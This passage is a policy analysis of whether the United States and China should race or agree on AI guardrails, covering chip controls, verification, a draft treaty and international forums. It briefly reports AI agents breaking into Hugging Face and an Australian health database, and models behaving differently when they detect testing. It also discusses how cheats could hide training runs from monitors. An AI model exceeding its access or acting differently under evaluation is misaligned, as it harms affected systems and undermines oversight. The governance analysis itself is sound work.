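Which payoffs are more realistic depends on what advanced AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect that the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others, and that the system's operators will keep it under control. On this view, the payoffs without accidents are about right, except that the payoff for racing alone should be far larger than 4.

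Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" make similar forecasts about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they think people will probably lose control of superintelligence, so the harm from an accident outweighs everything else in the table. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of the work people do now without letting one country defeat the rest or ending civilisation. A country that fell behind would lose money but keep its independence, so misjudging its rival would be less dangerous.

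Two officials who agree about how powerful AI will be could therefore still disagree about racing, if one trusts developers to control it and the other doesn't. An official who fears accidents can cite the July breaches, but so could one who puts the accident cost below 1, because the breaches did limited damage.

Racing could also make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a government might fear its rival's AI would soon be able to find its missile submarines or shoot down its missiles. Even if unfounded, that fear might make the government quicker to strike in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts think countermeasures would defeat such systems. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were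 ahead.

The risk of war adds to the harm racing could do, which makes the payoffs with accidents more plausible than those without. But nobody can say whether the true harm is great enough to make holding back the better choice.

### Whether China is racing at all

The example assumes that both countries are tempted to race. Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used the phrase "The Most Dangerous Fiction" in the title of his analysis of the AI race. In April 2026 he and three co-authors published a paper on technology companies and other industry figures as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper to support their claim that a story of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States.

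Much of their evidence for the story comes from the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Beijing's "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, fits that view.

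Sceptics can reply that Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government's plan. Amadori and colleagues note that the chief executive of Alibaba has called artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model. Amadori and colleagues also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh himself calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, which is the idea behind the race. A cautious American official would worry that Beijing might reach the same conclusion and change its plans.

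The argument about the American narrative is more convincing about the Chinese government's stated policy than about what Chinese companies want. If the argument is right, Washington underestimates the chance that China would hold back and, by the arithmetic above, may be racing for no good reason. But it is hard to tell whether China does not want to race or lacks the chips to do so, and American export controls make it harder.

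### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of ability. Every model to top that index since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Because the average goes back to 2023, it may not describe the gap at the end of 2026.

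The gap appears to have narrowed. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This comparison is not between countries, but Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking ability alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models lagged by six to ten months.

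The answer depends heavily on the test, as Kimi K3's results show. Soon after its release, K3 came third on a widely used general index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 together, they found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software, though ahead of GLM-5.2. They used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack.

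Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent. That is compatible with a lag of several months, because two models can have similar average scores while only one can do the hardest tasks. For an agreement on guardrails, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in average scores.

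All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped.

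### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may help Chinese companies stay this close. It can be much cheaper than independently working out how to produce such answers. The US government accuses leading Chinese companies of distilling American models, and the Chinese government denies it.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right. Two models can give similar answers because one learned from the other, or because both learned from the same websites. An American company could search its records for accounts that asked its model huge numbers of questions, but it would also have to show who controlled those accounts.

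Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, as The Decoder's headline suggests, because a model trained on another model's answers will learn little about a subject that model refuses to discuss. But Moonshot may also have had too little computing power or given hacking a low priority.

The accusation weakens the case against slowing down, though some Americans use it to make that case. A company that learns by copying can catch up with the best model it has access to, but copying alone will not take it much further. The more China's progress depends on distillation, the more an American pause would slow China too. If China's denials are true, its companies can make progress without American models, and the United States would lose more of its lead by pausing. Either way, American companies can partly protect themselves by limiting access to their models, without an agreement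 with Beijing.

### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

The United States also tries to keep its lead by limiting China's supply of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips for several years but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and data centres sprang up in Southeast Asia to serve these companies. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to stop this. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

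The licence requirement applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's figure of about 330 presumably refers to a newer, faster chip. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 chips or more, so a Chinese company renting that much computing power in one data centre would exceed the limit.

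A company might try to stay under the limit by renting from several data centres, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share work. Chip suppliers are also expected to obtain records of who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre's operator cannot or will not provide these records, the supplier has to resolve the matter before selling. The rule also covers anyone who uses the chips to train a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

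These checks resemble those an international agreement on computing power would need to establish who is using large numbers of chips and for what. But they serve one country's policy against another, and the Commerce Department's legal position gives Beijing some reason for distrust. The department previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that the rules have barred such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023.

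Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more time to be careful. But they also suggest to Chinese officials that the United States intends to keep China behind, which makes those officials less likely to believe an American promise to slow down. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and more Chinese chip factories would make the world's supply of AI chips harder to track. The Business Times reports that shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose as much as 9 percent after the announcement, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent, though share prices show only what investors expect.

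### What inspectors could watch

Advanced chips are the natural place to start checking, because very few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main international list of nuclear exports has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording each sale in a registry. Inspectors would visit a random sample of owners to check that the chips were where the registry listed them. Future chips could also report their own location and stop working if they failed to do so.

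A registry would miss many of the chips already sold, and smugglers keep no records for inspectors to examine. American authorities suspect the Singapore-based company Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

Large data centres are harder to hide than chips. Satellites can photograph them, and analysts can study the power lines that supply them. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But photographs don't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and neither government would readily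 admit inspectors to a military site.

A government could learn about training runs by requiring companies to announce large ones in advance and give auditors regular reports on how they use their chips. Belfield describes a way to test the reports. An auditor sends a puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, and if the answer comes back late, the chip may be busy with an unannounced run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. The method fails if the company has kept some of its chips off the auditor's list.

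Outsiders can test a finished model more easily if its developer publishes the parameters. Moonshot does this for K3, so British and American testers could examine the model without the company's permission. Chinese testers would need American companies to give them access to closed models. Testers also cannot examine a model that its developer has kept secret, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

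Most of these tools are unfinished. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that methods for monitoring what chips are doing must still advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by a government. If the parties did not trust the methods, they could show each other's inspectors everything that ran on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it. A shutdown is simple to check, but it would also stop ordinary AI services.

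### The most demanding draft treaty

Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley have written a draft treaty that would need nearly all of these methods at once. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques could well wipe out humanity, so they want governments to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

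The draft limits training by the number of calculations a run uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴, require official approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs free of controls. The ban would start at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ calculations at which the Chinese standards body TC260 and a bipartisan American bill would merely give a model extra attention. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many calculations as the draft would allow, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times as many.

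Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By a rough calculation, that many chips running at half their top speed would take about four years to reach the banned level, but only two weeks to reach the level that needs approval. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored ones.

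The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A council of the United States and China would run the agreement and could add members. Violators would face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt their projects.

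People could go on using existing AI models. Scher and colleagues considered this safe because, when they wrote the draft in 2025, they did not think existing models could cause a catastrophe. After the breaches of July 2026, some governments might also want to control the use of the newest models. That would be much harder than controlling training, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

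Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose secrets. An authoritarian government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course also carries a greater risk of abuse of power, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. They say the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and propose building up to it from modest exchanges of information.

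A shorter or looser agreement would not need such extensive measures. The draft includes them because it is meant to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence, even in secret. Two governments that wanted only to delay the next few frontier models by several months could concentrate on the largest data centres and leave small clusters alone.

### What falling computing needs do to monitoring

The draft's limits would soon become ineffective if research continued. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer calculations, and Barnett cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need only 10²² in about four years at the slower rate, or in a little over a year at the faster rate. Sixteen unregistered chips could then train it in two weeks.

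Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they would have to keep doing so. At the slower rate, the number of chips anyone could safely own without monitoring would fall from 16 to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and say it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could. This is their main reason for restricting research. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven.

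A cheat could also spread one large training run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. Frontier companies already publish research on how to do this efficiently. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual traffic such a run would create, but he thinks a skilled developer might disguise it.

A promise to delete a dangerous model would be the hardest to check. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. A government could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. He favours early restrictions anyway, but the problem of proving deletion doesn't depend on his views about superintelligence.

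### Whether anyone could check China's compliance

McGuire calls an agreement to limit China's progress "impossible to verify", which is true of some promises. No available method could show that China had deleted a model, or that none of its laboratories was working on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that a government might run a secret project despite the measures in their draft.

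His argument is weaker if he means a limit on the largest training runs. Those still need very large numbers of chips, and Barnett says most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few big data centres. A government that tried to hide such a run would have to conceal the building, its power supply and the purchase of the chips. It might succeed at a military site, but it could not be sure of succeeding. Such runs will become easier to hide as they need less computing power.

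How much certainty a government needs depends on what it would lose if its rival cheated. In the example, a country whose rival secretly raced got −2, and needed to be just over 50 percent sure of the rival before holding back. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might put the loss at −100, and the country would then need to be more than 99 percent sure. People who agree about how well inspections work can therefore disagree about whether they justify holding back.

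China would find it just as hard to check American compliance. Most AI chips are in American data centres, so Chinese inspectors would have more to examine than American inspectors would. The two countries would also have to agree on how to treat chips smuggled into China. If Beijing declared them, it would give Washington evidence for new export controls, but if it left them out, its declaration would be false. Both governments would probably need to promise in the agreement not to use inspection findings to enforce their trade rules.

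The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites in the START treaties although they deeply distrusted each other. Barnett takes this as evidence that rivals can agree to such checks when they fear the alternative enough. But data centres, unlike missiles, have commercial uses. A single centre may hold the private information of thousands of companies, which would have their own objections to foreign inspectors.

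To encourage countries to accept inspections, Belfield suggests letting only those that meet international safeguards import the most advanced chips. This would give China a strong reason to cooperate, but Washington would have to relax its export controls. McGuire and Sheehan both reject trading chips for safety.

Some preparations would be useful even without an agreement. Barnett wants governments to equip new chips with location tracking and tell each other where their major data centres are. He would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power from a few large providers instead of owning chips, because rented chips stay in places that officials can find. The November rule limits that option for Chinese companies. If they lose access to data centres in Malaysia, they may turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, and American officials will find it harder to learn how they use those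 chips.

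## Whether to start with two countries or many

MIRI's draft treaty begins with the United States and China and allows other countries to join. Two governments can usually agree faster than the 193 members of the United Nations, and these two have most of the AI capability. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. An agreement between them would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power, but it would not bind someone in a third country who runs a downloaded model.

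Talks between two countries also stop when the countries fall out, as the official AI talks did for two years after the Geneva meeting. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

The United States and China kept some contact through wider forums. In 2024 both governments supported two UN resolutions on AI, which Siddiqui and colleagues mention among the steps that followed the Bletchley summit. The United States drafted one and China drafted the other. The General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution weeks after the Geneva talks. Neither resolution is binding, so this support shows that the two governments could still agree on general language, but not that they could have agreed on limits.

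### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain announced its AI safety summit in June 2023 and had a signed declaration five months later. Some British politicians objected to inviting China. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the invitation as prudent, on the grounds that wider participation can temper rivalry between governments. But China took part in only some of the work. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models.

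South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. The United States signed both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement. China attended the ministers' session but signed neither text, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined 15 other companies in promising to publish safety frameworks. Before the following summit, the ministers planned to work out at what point a model's abilities would pose a severe risk.

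That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. France called it the "AI Action Summit" and put more weight on investment, public benefit and energy use. China signed the final statement, but the United States refused, as did Britain, whose government wanted more on national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, but it contains only voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

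| Summit | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | Catastrophic risks of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended and signed | Attended the ministers' session, did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Attended and signed | Investment, public benefit, sustainability |
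| New Delhi, February 2026 | Attended and signed | Signed | Access to AI and economic development |

The summits lost their focus on safety as the number of signatories grew, but the growth may not be the cause. The American government changed three weeks before the Paris summit, and each new host could choose the subject because the series has no permanent secretariat. Much smaller groups have also lost that focus. At Évian in June 2026, the leaders of the G7, seven rich democracies, concentrated on children's safety online, supply chains and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, which their ministers had updated weeks earlier.

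A small meeting will not keep to the subject of guardrails unless its members agree on that subject beforehand. The summits do show that the United States and China will attend a meeting hosted by a third country, even when talks between them have stopped.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments discuss it with companies, scientists and civil society.

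The panel has 40 members, and no country may have more than two. They serve as individuals, not for their governments, and were chosen through an independent review from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Washington opposed the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

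In its first report, in July, the panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Leaving out recommendations might make the findings easier for Washington to use, but negotiators would have to get their proposals elsewhere.

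The panel has worked quickly for a UN body. By September it had published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complains that many of the UN's deliberative processes date from "an era of telegrams". That criticism fits the Global Dialogue better than the panel. Governments committed in September 2024 to holding the Dialogue, and it first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026.

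Every UN member had a seat at the Geneva meeting, and 170 countries sent representatives, according to one of the co-chairs in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and public services) first. Most other groups put safety first. A UN conference on guardrails would therefore probably have to offer developing countries some help with access to AI before they would spend much time on the risk of systems escaping human control.

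The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. Several experts at a Brookings discussion later in July thought the meeting had gone fairly well, and more than one called it the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, though others found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel has a three-year term.

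### The Security Council briefing

As president of the UN Security Council in September 2026, France convened the briefing at which Amodei and Altman spoke, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

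Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models, covering both misuse and loss of control, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Bengio told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", because the race resulted from the companies' own choices.

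The United States and China replied very differently. Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

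The Security Council is the only forum that has both the United States and China as permanent members and can pass resolutions that bind every country in the UN. But either of them can veto a resolution, so the Council would bring both governments together without making them any more likely to agree.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning that AI could become the exclusive domain of a few countries and companies, according to Dzodin's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according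 to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Russia accepted it later that month, the Russian news site Klerk.ru reports. The organisation is independent of the UN, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although its members promise to uphold the UN Charter. Its independence is slightly at odds with Beijing's stated preference for the UN as the main channel.

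The 29 original signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. No G7 or European Union country was among them, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* also omits India, South Korea and Singapore, and Oman is the only Gulf state on it. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference in Shanghai that week, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of those represented did not sign.

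WAICO's members want to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but China is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier. The members could agree on training courses or on technical standards for products they buy from China. If they adopted a limit on frontier AI without the United States, it would not cover most of the developers it was meant for. Harvey Dzodin, writing in China Daily, compares WAICO to CERN, the physics laboratory that 12 European countries founded in 1954 and its members run by consensus. The comparison is too favorable to WAICO, because no CERN member dominates particle physics or sells its results to the others.

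The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, bringing it to 24 signatories. Kazakhstan also joined in June, then signed up to WAICO in July and offered to host a regional office. Evidently some governments don't want to choose between the two. But with two groups, a government that dislikes one set of rules can look for a forum whose rules suit it better, which the Carnegie paper lists among the main weaknesses of having many institutions.

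### What other countries fear from a deal between two

At the ceremonies in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked there for wider access to advanced models and computing power. UN officials also complain that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules.

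A deal between the United States and China could hurt such countries. If the two agreed to ban new open-weight models above a certain level of ability, a hospital in Nairobi that ran a free Chinese model on its own computers might have to keep using an old version or pay an American or Chinese company for access. The rule might still be justified, but the two governments would have much less reason than Kenya to consider the harm to such hospitals.

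Third countries can also be victims of AI accidents. On the day of the Security Council briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. This incident is better evidence that such accidents cross borders than the July breaches are. It also exposes a gap in the incident channel, because the September texts would not require the United States or China to tell Australia anything.

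Nuclear treaties offer some support for starting with two countries, but they also show the risk of leaving others out. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the partial test ban of 1963 among themselves, and more than 100 countries signed it within months. But France and China, which were building their own arsenals, refused to join, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow had largely drafted, as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Most countries accepted both treaties, but the ones that refused were able to break the rules, which is a good reason to include other AI-developing countries early.

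### What particular countries could bring

Singapore would probably be the easiest place for scientists to meet, because it already organises the Singapore Consensus conferences and American visa rules would not apply there. But it has little power to press either government. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described it to the Security Council as "a tiny city state", according to a United Nations transcript.

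Britain has more technical help to offer, because its AI Security Institute has tested leading models from both the United States and China. Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. It has also held its own intergovernmental dialogue on AI with China, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and will chair the G20 in 2027. But Beijing may see it mainly as an American ally.

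France is good at getting company heads to attend. It brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral AI to meet the G7 leaders in Évian, and invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to the summit as partners. Its record with Washington is weaker, since the Paris summit was the only one of the four AI summits whose text the United States refused to sign.

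India is the only host since Bletchley to have persuaded both the United States and China to sign, though the text committed them to very little. According to GCSP, India and many developing countries judge AI rules by who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. If India accepted a set of guardrails, other governments would find it harder to dismiss them as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves. India's border dispute with China could make Beijing wary of another summit there.

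South Korea could contribute a working law, the AI Framework Act, which identifies high-performance systems partly by the computing power used to train them. The reference point is about 10²⁶ calculations, as in China. Korean companies also produce much of the advanced memory in AI chips, so their sales records would help inspectors count those chips. President Lee Jae Myung has also shown interest, chairing the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

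The Gulf states matter mainly because of their data centres. American companies are building very large ones in the United Arab Emirates, and an agreement that tracked chips only in the United States and China would miss the chips there. G42, an Emirati AI company, has published a safety framework under which a model gets closer scrutiny as its abilities pass set thresholds. The Emirates could therefore be a useful place to try out inspections, provided the US government, which controls the export of the chips, agreed.

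### Three designs

Organisers could begin with the United States and China alone, with perhaps eight or ten countries that develop AI, or with all UN members. The ratings below are rough and depend heavily on what the meeting is meant to produce.

| Design | Speed | Legitimacy | Chance that both powers attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China first | Four months from the May 2026 announcement to the September texts, but a quarrel can halt everything | Low in other countries | High while relations are good |
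| Small group of AI-developing countries | Five months from announcement to declaration at Bletchley | Moderate, and higher if India and other developing countries take part | Fair, depending on the host and agenda |
| UN conference | Probably years | Highest | High for China; American officials might attend but would probably refuse any rules |

Bilateral talks are well suited to settling issues that most directly affect the United States and China, such as who answers the incident line. But a third government could keep them to a schedule and circulate a draft, and either country might more readily accept wording from Singapore than from its rival.

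Some recent evidence suggests that a small group could attract both countries. The United States and China both signed the "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies" around the time of a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina in 2026, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*. Kratsios also met China's science minister there. Signing principles is much easier than accepting a limit, but the meeting took place in the United States under an administration that says it opposes global governance.

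Choosing the members would be awkward. Beijing has objected to "exclusive groups" since 2023, so it would probably reject a list of American allies, while Washington might object to Russia. The G20 avoids some of this argument because its membership is already set. It includes Britain, France, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, but not Singapore or the Emirates, which its chair could invite as guests. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, offered some political justification for small groups when she said, in remarks about protecting children, that governments did not have to wait for a structure that all 193 members accepted.

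Washington's stated position is the strongest argument against the UN conference. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. American officials still go to UN meetings on AI, so the more likely failure is that the United States attends the conference and then disowns its text. Any agreement would then leave out the country with three-quarters of the largest machines' computing power.

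A wide agreement can sometimes survive the absence of a major power. In 1944 the United States invited its allies and neutral countries to Chicago to write rules for civil aviation. Fifty-two countries signed, but the Soviet Union stayed away and did not join the resulting organisation until 1970. Most Soviet aircraft stayed in Soviet airspace during those years and did little harm to other countries, whereas models built by a country outside an AI agreement would be in use everywhere from the first day.

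The designs can also follow one another. Washington and Beijing could define a reportable incident, a group of AI-developing countries could test the definition and extend the warnings to countries such as Australia, and the UN could then open the result to everyone. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN's universal processes might eventually bring together the US-China deal and the work of smaller coalitions. This order would suit Washington best, because it could stop after the first step. Other governments would therefore have reason to ask for a date for the second step before welcoming the US-China agreement.
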